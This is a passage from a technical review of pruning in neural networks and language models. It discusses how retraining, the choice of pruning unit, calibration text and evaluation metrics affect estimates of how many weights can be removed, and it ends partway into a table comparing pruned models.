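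The amount and kind of retraining text mattered more than the schedule. When Jang and colleagues ran BEST on 67 million tokens of C4, a collection of web pages, its perplexity at 70% sparsity was 12.58 instead of 7.52. This is worse than the 11.60 it reached at 90% sparsity with the larger budget, so changing the retraining text and its amount did more harm than deleting two-thirds of the remaining weights. Because the two runs differed in both the kind and the amount of text, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

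Retraining can also lower the loss more on the text it uses than on other text. A model pruned with ELSA, a method described below, and retrained on C4 had an extra loss at 70% sparsity of 0.66 nats on C4 and 0.88 on WikiText-2, so it would meet a tolerance of 0.75 nats only on C4.

A network will look less prunable than it is if it is retrained with a poorly tuned learning rate. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) found that several pruning papers had used severely suboptimal training settings, and that a larger learning rate after pruning could raise performance considerably. Jang and colleagues found that higher sparsities needed larger learning rates, up to ten times larger on LLaMA-2-7B at 99% sparsity than at 70%, but that using a large rate from the first step made the loss spike.

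### Why pruning without retraining fails near 70%

Many researchers had come to regard 50–70% as the limit for large language models, because methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda break down beyond it. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, argued that the limit comes from pruning each layer to reproduce its own dense output. They identified three weaknesses in this approach:

- A sparse layer can almost never reproduce the dense output exactly, and the small errors compound as they pass through the later layers.
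- The dense model's intermediate outputs may not be the best ones for a sparse model. Matching them rules out other solutions, and earlier layers stay fixed even if a later change makes them a poor fit.
- The error in a layer's output is only a stand-in for the model's loss on text. Matching the outputs perfectly on a small calibration set could overfit to that set.

The errors are small enough for the model to tolerate at 50% sparsity but much larger at 70%, and no step in the procedure corrects the final predictions.

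ELSA, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, works on the model's actual loss. It keeps two copies of the weights, one that it trains normally and one that always has the required number of zeros, and it alternates between them:

1. Train the normal copy to lower the loss on text, with a penalty for being far from the sparse copy.
2. Make a new sparse copy by taking the trained weights, adding the accumulated disagreement from step 3, and zeroing the entries whose removal would raise the loss least.
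3. Add the remaining difference between the copies to a running total, so that weights that keep disagreeing feel a growing pull toward agreement.

As the two copies converge, the trained weights gradually become sparse. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, ELSA reached a perplexity of 26.97 on WikiText-2, compared with 1,430 for SparseGPT and about 20,000 for Wanda. ELSA took about 7 GPU-hours, while SparseGPT took a quarter of a GPU-hour.

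Most of this improvement came from training on the loss. When Lee and colleagues pruned with Wanda and then retrained all the surviving weights for a matched budget, perplexity fell from about 20,000 to 42.40, a 6.2-nat reduction in loss. ELSA reduced the loss by another 0.45 nats by coordinating pruning and training better. Limiting what could change gave a worse result. After the same Wanda pruning, perplexity was 92.66 with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on correction to each table of weights.

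The perplexity of 26.97 is about five times that of the dense model, an extra loss of 1.6 nats, though Lee and colleagues describe the result as pruning to almost 90% "without significant performance degradation". Their experiments are good evidence that the collapse near 70% is a limit of the one-shot methods, but much weaker evidence that 90% of the weights were unnecessary. The later BEST results are stronger evidence that the one-shot methods are the limit, since the extra loss at 90% sparsity falls to 0.75 nats.

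If a model breaks down when 70% of its weights are removed without retraining, that does not show that it needs 30% of its weights. The deleted weights may also have mattered in a model that still works with 95% removed after half a billion tokens of further training, because that training could have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate.

### Removing heads and layers

Much less of a network can be removed when whole components are pruned, although some early results looked dramatic. Michel (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that a large share of the attention heads in translation models and BERT could be removed after training without significantly affecting performance, and that some layers still worked with a single head. Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), reported that several open language models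 could lose up to half of their layers with little damage to question-answering accuracy if they were retrained a little afterwards.

A transformer can lose an entire layer and still run because each layer adds its output to a running total. If the numbers entering a layer are x, the numbers leaving it are x + f(x), where f is the function the layer computes. Deleting the layer passes x to the next layer unchanged. In a deep layer, f(x) is often small compared with x, so the next layer receives nearly the same input as before.

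Without retraining, though, halving the number of layers is disastrous. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) compared structured methods on Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity. A baseline that removes whole layers, called UIDL and apparently the method of Gromov and colleagues, raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.41 to 52,736. The paper's own method, Putri, removes individual neurons and groups of attention heads. After deleting neurons from a layer, it readjusts the surviving weights, much as SparseGPT does. Its perplexity was 39.25, which is poor, but the model still worked to some extent. Gromov and colleagues allowed retraining and measured question-answering accuracy, so the two results do not contradict each other.

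In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) investigated why some attention heads are expendable. A head must distribute all of its attention, even when no earlier word is relevant, and many heads put the surplus on the meaningless marker at the start of the text. Sok and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to this marker. In Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, deleting any single head that gave it a lot of attention barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. These heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, which may help explain why those layers are easier to remove.

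They then used the score to delete many components together. On Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%, deleting heads raised the perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, and deleting whole layers by the same score raised it to 2,017. Ratios for heads and layers are hard to compare, because most of a layer's weights lie outside its attention heads, but the layer result is still a clear failure. The choice of metric also changes which heads look expendable. A head-removal method adapted from Wanda had a lower perplexity than the attention score, 10.75, but also a lower average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, 57% against 63%.

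#### Are similar layers close together or spread out?

Methods that delete a block of neighbouring layers rely on redundant layers being side by side. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* by comparing the numbers entering every pair of layers in five models. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, similarity was mostly limited to nearby layers, while in the Qwen3 models it extended across the whole depth. The average similarity over all pairs is about 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B.

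The pruning method LoRP groups similar layers into clusters, removes one layer from each, and then takes the remaining deletions from whichever cluster still has the most similar layers. When removing seven layers, it chose layers 10 and 22 to 27 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. LoRP raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity, averaged over three texts, from 13.69 to 27.92, while three earlier methods raised it to between 190 and 263. The benefit of spreading the deletions is good evidence that removable layers are in different places in different model families.

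Similar layers may still do different jobs, as Yun and colleagues point out. Because each layer adds only a modest amount to the running total, two layers can receive similar inputs and compute different things from them. Yun and colleagues also compared LoRP with Shortened LLaMA, which picks layers for removal step by step. On Qwen3-8B, Shortened LLaMA removed layers 2, 15 to 18, 20 and 21, and only layer 20 was also in LoRP's set. Shortened LLaMA had a lower perplexity, at 21.06, but its average accuracy on nine tests was also slightly lower, at 54.9% against 56.7% for LoRP. Removing either of two almost entirely different sets of seven layers had a similar effect on performance, so there is no single list of redundant layers in this model. This could happen if several parts of the network did overlapping work, but it would also happen if most middle and late layers made small, separate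 refinements.

One can also find removable layers without running the model. Yun and Lim (2026), in *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy*, compared the weights that write each layer's results into the running total. Across three models, with 19–25% of the layers removed and no retraining, their method averaged 57.4% accuracy, against 57.9% for LoRP and 43.0% for a method that deletes the layers with the smallest weights. The unpruned models averaged about 69.5%. Similarity between layers was a much better guide than weight size, but even the best method lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

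The next table compares how much the loss on WikiText-2 rises when different units are removed without retraining. The models differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Unit removed | Method and model | Share removed | Perplexity, dense → pruned | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B | 50% | 5.68 → 7.22 | 0.24 |
| Single weights | SparseGPT, LLaMA-2-7B | 70% | 5.47 → 26.02 | 1.56 |
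| Neurons and heads | Putri, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 6.41 → 39.25 | 1.81 |
| Whole layers | LoRP, Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 layers | 6.24 → 27.88 | 1.50 |
| Whole layers | UIDL, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 6.41 → 52,736 | 9.02 |

Removing 22% of the layers did about as much damage as removing 70% of the individual weights. Weights that matter little are scattered through the network, so deleting whole heads or layers also removes important weights. Each layer can therefore have a lot of spare capacity even when few whole layers can be removed.

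### What a prunability report must state

Blalock and colleagues found that pruning methods were hard to compare because the field lacked standard benchmarks and metrics. They released ShrinkBench, an open-source tool for evaluating the methods the same way.

The 2026 papers still report different perplexities for the same unpruned model. For Llama-3.1-8B on WikiText-2, Yun and colleagues report 6.24, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues 6.41, and Sok and colleagues 7.71. The lowest and highest differ by 0.21 nats, nearly as much as the loss increases when SparseGPT removes half of LLaMA-7B's weights.

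Figures for pruned models vary even more. For Wanda on LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity without retraining, Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of about 20,000 and Jang and colleagues report 9,313, although the two groups share several members. With retraining, the figures are 42.40 and 15.61, a difference of one nat in loss, and the most likely cause is the amount of retraining. This makes it risky to copy a baseline from another paper. Jang and colleagues copied ELSA's figures into one comparison, but they also ran BEST with ELSA's text and token budget. At 95% sparsity, BEST still had a lower perplexity than ELSA, 24.34 against 38.91, but the gap was much smaller than with BEST's full token budget, which gave 13.48.

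A reader can interpret a prunability figure only if the report gives:

- the loss of the dense model, measured on the same text and with the same context length as the pruned one;
- the share of weights removed, and which of the model's weights the percentage covers, even if the unit is a head or a layer;
- the score, whether the ranking was within each layer or across the model, and whether the deletions happened at once or gradually;
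- the number of tokens of retraining, the source of the text, and how the researchers chose the learning rate;
- the extra loss at several sparsities, on text that played no part in the pruning or retraining, so that readers can apply their own tolerance;
- results for a randomly pruned network and for the dense network, each with the same retraining.

The random control matters because retraining alone can make up for a bad choice of weights, as it did for the randomly pruned image networks. Extra training may also change the loss of any model, so a dense control is needed too. Jang and colleagues, for instance, compared their retrained sparse models with the original LLaMA-2-7B, which had no extra training.

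For example, the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B has a loss of 1.70 nats per token on WikiText-2, in windows of 2,048 tokens. Gradually deleting 95% of its weights raises the loss to 2.60, and deleting 99% raises it to 2.98. This procedure ranks weights across the whole model by a curvature-based score and uses 524 million tokens of SlimPajama for retraining. If the tolerated increase in loss is 1 nat, the model's prunability under this procedure is between 95% and 99%. With SparseGPT and no retraining, it is below 70%.

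## Checking what a pruned network has lost

An average score can stay nearly the same after pruning even if the deleted weights mattered. Improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others, or severe damage can affect too few inputs to change the average much. Suppose the loss of LLaMA-2-7B rose by a full nat on 5% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. The average would rise by only 0.05 nats, taking perplexity from 5.47 to 5.75, well within a tolerance of 0.25 nats. But on the affected tokens, the correct token would have only 37% of its former probability. The weights may also have supported an ability that the test does not measure.

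### Individual examples

The simplest check is to compare the dense and pruned networks' answers on each input. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Networks with different random starting weights disagree on some images even without pruning, so the researchers compared groups of networks. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each of several sparsities up to 90%, gradually deleting small weights during training. They called an image a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE) if the pruned group's most common label for it differed from the dense group's. This definition does not depend on the correct label, so some PIEs are images that the dense networks got wrong.

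Pruning 90% of the weights in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, from 76.68% to 72.60%. But the label that the networks most often predicted changed for 5,136 images, or 10.27% of the test set. These images were already hard for unpruned networks, which correctly classified 39.81% of a sample of them, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set.

To find out why PIEs were hard, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. About 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. About 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. So some of the changed answers are not really errors and don't show that the network has lost anything, as when it switches from "canoe"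 to "paddle" for a photograph that shows both.

Hooker and colleagues also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy, using a 5% significance threshold. The table compares their ImageNet results for pruning with those for rounding the weights to 16-bit numbers, which hardly alters a network.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | PIEs |
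|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The rounding row gives a rough idea of how much disagreement arises by chance. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a 5% threshold would flag about 50 of them even if nothing had changed. Each group contained separately trained networks, so the 2,019 PIEs are probably close to the number on which two groups of dense networks would disagree. By this standard, there is little sign of damage at 30% sparsity. At 50%, there is clear evidence that some classes suffered more than others, but the number of changed images is hardly above the level expected by chance. At 70% and 90%, both measures are well above it.

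Among the classes with a significant change, the average loss was also much larger than the average gain, so a minority of classes bore most of the damage. Pruned networks also lost relatively more accuracy on images with blur, noise or fog. Such tests matter because a network can do well on normal test data and still fail on unusual inputs, as some of the BERT subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues studied did.

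#### Answers that flip

In language models, the gains and losses in correct answers can cancel almost completely. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct after compression. As they deleted more of Llama2-13b's weights with Wanda, accuracy on MMLU barely changed but the share of flips rose steadily. The same happened as they removed more of the model's last layers. Most of their measurements concerned quantization, where accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original across six schemes and seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

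The balance between gains and losses is odd, because a correct answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how close the model was to giving a different answer, which they measured as the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. With one 4-bit scheme, the model changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

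Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and compression changes 5% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. It loses 30 correct answers. If half of the 60 changed wrong answers become correct, it also gains 30. Accuracy is still 60%, although 6% of the answers have flipped between correct and wrong and another 3% have changed from one wrong option to another.

A flip proves that the deleted weights affected the output, but not that the model lost an ability, since many flips happen on questions where the model was nearly guessing. Dutta and colleagues found evidence in quantized models that flips are more than harmless noise. They had the models write free-form answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded the results. Models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. The test did not include pruned models.

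Perplexity has the same weakness, because it depends only on the average log-probability. A model that gives two correct words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same perplexity as one that gives them 0.25 and 1. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization shifted the log-probabilities of individual tokens up and down almost symmetrically, so most of the shifts cancelled. They recommend also reporting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. For one token, this is

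D = Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the dense and compressed models give to each possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so differences on separate tokens can't cancel. On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips, with a correlation of 0.981.

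Neither number replaces accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nikolić and colleagues that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree, not which is better. A pruned model that had improved on the original would also have a positive divergence.

### Harder tasks

A model can keep a low perplexity and still lose particular abilities, because most tokens in ordinary text don't require them. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced the LLM-KICK benchmark on the grounds that perplexity misses subtle changes in what a compressed model can do. Some of its tasks, such as short factual questions, need knowledge the model stored during its original training. Others supply the necessary knowledge in the prompt, and the rest test whether the model follows instructions.

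Comparing a pruned model's answers with and without the relevant fact in the prompt helps to identify what pruning removed. If the model can't recall a fact but answers correctly when the prompt contains it, it has lost the stored fact but not the ability to use it. The benchmark counts a compressed model as "matching" on a task if its score is no more than a chosen amount below the dense model's. A model can therefore match on one task but not on another at the same sparsity, so its prunability has to be measured separately for each ability.

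#### Reasoning models

Pruning damages reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, more easily than ordinary language models. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, attribute part of this to the calibration text. Methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda usually score weights using web pages, which may never activate the parts of the model that do the reasoning. The weights in those parts then receive small inputs during calibration and appear unused.

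Nguyen and colleagues instead calibrated on the model's own solutions to mathematics problems:

1. Sample 16 solutions to each problem and keep the problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong, until there are 128.
2. Take one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.
3. Block later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time, and measure how much the model's predictions change.
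4. Give more weight to the influential sentences of correct solutions and less to those of incorrect ones, then run the pruning method as usual.

They pruned two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with SparseGPT at sparsities from 10% to 90%, and defined collapse as accuracy below 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. All the calibration texts gave similar results up to 30% sparsity. With web text or either of two earlier kinds of reasoning text, the 1.5-billion-parameter version collapsed between 60% and 70% sparsity, and the 7-billion version between 70% and 80%. With the new calibration, accuracy at 70% sparsity was still about 6% for the smaller version and about 46% for the larger one, but both had collapsed at 80%.

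Accuracy is poor well before the collapse. At 50% sparsity with web calibration, the small version solved 32.8% of the problems, down from 80.2%. It also often failed to stop, and 52.2% of its answers reached or nearly reached the length limit, compared with 0.8% for the dense model. A perplexity test cannot detect this because the model only has to predict the next token of existing text.

A less aggressive experiment shows that pruning lowers accuracy on hard problems first. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, deleted neurons holding 20% of the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter version and kept all its attention heads. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 3.1 on MATH-500, and by 14.0 on AIME, a mathematics competition. When they sorted the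 MATH-500 problems by how long the dense model took to solve them, accuracy did not fall on the shorter half but fell by 10.5 points on the longest fifth.

Even on GSM8K, where accuracy held up best, the pruned model's chains of thought averaged 799 tokens instead of 386. Nearly all the extra length came from answers the model finished. The deleted neurons had evidently made its reasoning more efficient, which we would not learn from measuring accuracy alone.

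| Model | Removed | Text used to score the weights | Test | Accuracy, dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% of parameters, as neurons | Its own reasoning | GSM8K | 87.6% → 85.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% of parameters, as neurons | Its own reasoning | AIME | 49.5% → 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% of parameters, as neurons | Prompts only | AIME | 61.4% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% of single weights | Web pages | MATH-500 | 94.8% → 54.8% |
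| Qwen3-8B | 50% of single weights | Its own reasoning, reweighted | MATH-500 | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% of single weights | Web pages | MATH-500 | 88.4% → 4.8% |

Jing and colleagues describe the experiment by Jiang and colleagues that produced the AIME result for Qwen3-8B. Jiang and colleagues raised the pruned model's accuracy from 2.2% to 25.7% by scoring the neurons on the dense model's own answers and giving more weight to the answers that pruning had damaged most.

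The two MATH-500 rows for Qwen3-8B are the most informative. The removed half of the weights seems essential when web pages are used to choose it, and almost irrelevant when mathematics solutions are used. Choosing the weights better may therefore raise the collapse points above. But Nguyen and colleagues tested their pruned models only on mathematics and programming. Scoring weights on mathematics protects the ones that mathematics needs, so the models may have lost more on other kinds of text.

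### Internal features

Tests of behavior can't cover every input, so some researchers compare the internal activity of dense and pruned networks. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) counted the units in ResNet-50 that respond to a concept people can recognise. The count stayed the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone, but it doesn't show whether the same units still responded to the same concepts.

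A sparse autoencoder allows a closer comparison. It is a small network that researchers train to describe the activity at one point in a model as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers at that point. For each token, the autoencoder computes how strongly every feature is present, keeps the strongest few, and adds up their directions to reconstruct the original numbers. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

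Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) applied this tool to three models with one or two billion parameters (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). They pruned each model to as much as 60% sparsity, with magnitude pruning and with Wanda, and did not retrain it. They then trained separate autoencoders on a middle layer of the dense and pruned models, keeping 64 active features per token. They counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

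Features that were rarely active in the dense model survived pruning better than frequently active ones. In Llama 3.2 1B with 30% of weights removed by Wanda, 95.7% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. The model still worked, with a perplexity of 20.9, up from 17.7 before pruning. The gap was larger in Gemma 3 1B after 30% magnitude pruning, where 76.0% of the rarest fifth and 14.6% of the most frequent fifth survived, but perplexity had risen from 64 to 333. In 15 of the 17 conditions, survival fell strongly as features became more frequent.

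Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so deleting weights anywhere tends to disturb them. This would be surprising given Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning hurts most on unusual images. Both could be true, since a model may keep the direction for a rare feature but lose the ability to use it correctly.

But the matching has a serious problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. So the list of features depends mostly on the autoencoder's training run, and we can't treat it as an inventory of the model's contents. They respond that 50–80% of features matched between dense and lightly pruned models, far more than between seeds.

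The comparison between dense and pruned models is weaker than it seems because it used seed 0 as the reference. If the autoencoders for the two models started from the same random directions, that shared start could explain much of their agreement. It could also explain why rare features survive. A feature that is seldom active changes little during training, so it would stay near its starting direction in both autoencoders, whatever pruning had done to the model. Matching dense and pruned models across different seeds would help separate the effect of a shared start from real similarity between the models.

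Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model. They switched off single features, passed the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model and measured the KL divergence from the original output. The effects of the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features differed by at most 1.2%. The researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict importance. However, the reconstruction missed roughly 36–41% of the variation in the dense models' activity, and this error may have hidden the effect of any one feature. The study is good evidence that pruning changes internal activity while perplexity is still tolerable, but weak evidence about which features survive.

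### Memorized text

Pruning can also damage one kind of behavior and leave others intact. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested whether attention heads that look redundant help a model recite its training data. They counted a training sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

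To find redundant heads, they kept the weights fixed and learned an on/off switch for each head. The training objective penalized each head that stayed on and any rise in loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As a control, they deleted the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five random choices.

| Model | Heads deleted | How they chose the heads | Perplexity | Sequences reproduced |
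|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | – | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | Learned switches | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | At random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | – | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | Learned switches | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | At random | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Random deletion also stopped most of the recitation, but only by damaging the model in general. When the choice of heads to delete was learned, the models predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than before and still lost most of their memorized sequences. Heads that were redundant for predicting this text thus contributed to recitation. Similarly, the layer that Le Cun and colleagues deleted mattered for squared error but not for the number of misread digits. The improvement in prediction may not extend to other text, because the switches were tuned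 on a separate part of the same collection.

There are two reasons to doubt how selective the effect is. First, the test includes only sequences that the dense model reproduced, so changing the model can only lower the count. Second, a single changed token breaks exact recitation. If pruning changed the model's top choice at just 5% of positions, independently of one another, only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the sequences would survive. Under the same assumption, the 91.5% drop in GPT-2-XL would require changes at about 7% of positions, which is no more dramatic than the flips that Dutta and colleagues found with unchanged accuracy.

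Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro have some evidence that memorized text suffers more than other text. They measured the gap between the scores of the model's top two tokens. In GPT-2-XL, this gap fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized sequences, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. They acknowledge that they still need a comparison with text that is equally predictable but not memorized.

The random control also has a flaw. A second experiment used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, to choose which heads to delete, and removed 558 of GPT-2-XL's heads instead of 729. The reported memorization counts for random deletion are identical in the two experiments, which is very unlikely when the numbers of deleted heads differ. The Pythia controls don't have this problem.

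### A few indispensable weights

The unevenness is greatest at the other end of the ranking, among the weights whose removal harms a network most. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics or programming in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's specialty than on general questions and conversation, then deleted neurons from either end of the ranking.

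The damage from pruning depends on which neurons are deleted as well as how many. Deleting the lowest-scoring 35% of neurons gradually lowered the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy from 94.47% to 57.85%. Deleting only the highest-scoring 10% reduced accuracy on the specialty to nearly zero, while answers on the general tasks stayed relatively similar to the original model's. Random deletion did more harm than deleting the lowest-scoring neurons at every level tested.

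In the most extreme case, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that deleting a single "super weight" can wreck a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test on a wider range of models and confirmed that such weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data and code are open. But the effect was not universal, and size alone did not identify a super weight, since deleting the largest weights sometimes had no effect. Super weights are identified by their link to an unusually large spike in the model's internal activity, and the pattern of spikes differs between model families.

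This result is compatible with high prunability, because sparsity counts every weight equally. A method that prunes half of a model's weights looks for the half that matters least, and its success doesn't show how much any remaining weight matters. One weight in a billion can be indispensable even if hundreds of millions of others can be removed.

Super weights also complicate the random controls in pruning experiments. If a model has one critical weight, random pruning at 10% sparsity will delete it about one time in ten. Random pruning would then seem fairly harmless with most seeds and catastrophic with a few, so a control with only one or two seeds can make it look more or less harmful than it is on average.

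A super weight also has no substitute, at least without retraining. If a model that depends on one has several overlapping mechanisms for the same task, they must all rely on that weight, so they can't be fully independent.

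## Testing whether the removable weights are excess capacity

If a network can lose many of its weights because it has excess capacity, a smaller network trained from scratch should do as well as the original. Widening a network while keeping the task the same should add only removable parts, and a more demanding task should leave fewer weights to remove. Researchers have tested all three predictions, with mixed results.

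### Small image classifiers trained from scratch

Liu and colleagues tested seven pruning methods on image classifiers. With each method, they pruned a large trained network, then trained a network of the same pruned shape from new random weights. They trained this smaller network once for as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the large network. Because the smaller network does less computation per epoch, they also trained it in a separate, longer run to bring the total computation closer to the large network's. On ImageNet, they at most doubled the number of epochs.

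The table gives some of their ImageNet accuracies, in percent. A channel is the output of one filter, and a residual block is a small group of layers.

| Dense network | What pruning removed | Dense | Pruned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Some filters | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| VGG-11 | 50% of channels | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
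| ResNet-50 | Residual blocks, leaving 26 layers | 76.12 | 71.82 | 72.55 | 73.41 |
| VGG-16 | 60% of single weights | 73.37 | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 60% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

When pruning removed whole filters, channels or blocks, the small networks that trained for longer beat the pruned ones. When it removed individual weights, the pruned networks did better, although by only 0.2 points for VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because very sparse networks are harder to train directly, because ImageNet is too complex a dataset, or because removing individual weights changes the distribution of the remaining ones more than removing channels does.

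However, a small network can match the pruned network without matching the dense one, and it has to match the dense one to show that the removed weights were excess capacity. The clearest example is VGG-Tiny, a version of VGG-16 that needs 15 times less computation. It lost 11.61 points of accuracy after pruning and retraining, and 11.58 points when Liu and colleagues trained it from scratch. The weights inherited from the large network evidently didn't help the small one, but the large network needed many of the weights that pruning removed. In the table, only VGG-11 and VGG-16 have a small network that did as well as the dense one.

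The results also differ between networks on the same data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a VGG-19 with 95% of its convolutional weights missing from the start reached 93.63% accuracy, compared with 93.50% for the dense network. PreResNet-110 with the same sparsity reached 91.55%, compared with 95.04% for its dense version. At least 95% of VGG-19's convolutional weights were therefore unnecessary for this task, while PreResNet-110 had much less excess capacity.

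Liu and colleagues copied the shapes of these small networks from the pruned large ones. In VGG-16, an automatic method that removed 60% of the channels left all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. The pattern was nearly the same in five separate runs. VGG networks with shapes found in this way needed a fifth as many parameters as uniformly thinned ones to reach the same accuracy. Testing only uniformly thinned networks would therefore have underestimated VGG's excess capacity.

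Finding the shape doesn't always require training the large network. Liu and colleagues applied the pattern from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and did much better than with uniform thinning. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning often removed similar fractions from every layer, so the shape it found had little or no advantage over a uniform one.

Later work challenged the finding that inherited weights are useless. Liu and colleagues had retrained their pruned ImageNet networks for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate from the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that pruned ResNet-34 networks retrained for 90 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule beat Liu and colleagues' best from-scratch results. The tests in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* also generally favoured retraining the pruned network, most clearly on ImageNet. If inherited weights help,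 then training the dense network was of some use, which supports the by-product explanation. But the small networks still came just as close to the dense ones.

### Small dense language models

The same comparison is harder for language models because training even a small one from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually compare pruned models with existing small ones. Jang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.67 on WikiText-2 for LLaMA-2-7B at 99% sparsity, which leaves about 70 million weights, and 27.60 for OPT-125M, a dense model with nearly twice as many weights.

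There are several reasons to discount the pruned model's apparent win over OPT-125M. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities per token are not strictly comparable. OPT-125M is also older, and Meta trained it on much less text. And the figure of 70 million assumes that pruning covered every weight. LLaMA-2-7B has two large tables that turn tokens into lists of 4,096 numbers and back, which together hold 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 262 million weights. Pruning methods for language models usually leave these tables alone. If they stayed dense, the pruned model has about 330 million weights, more than twice as many as OPT-125M.

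Comparing models from the same family avoids the problems with tokens and training data. Jang and colleagues pruned two larger models down to the nominal size of a smaller relative:

| Model | Sparsity | Weights kept (nominal) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
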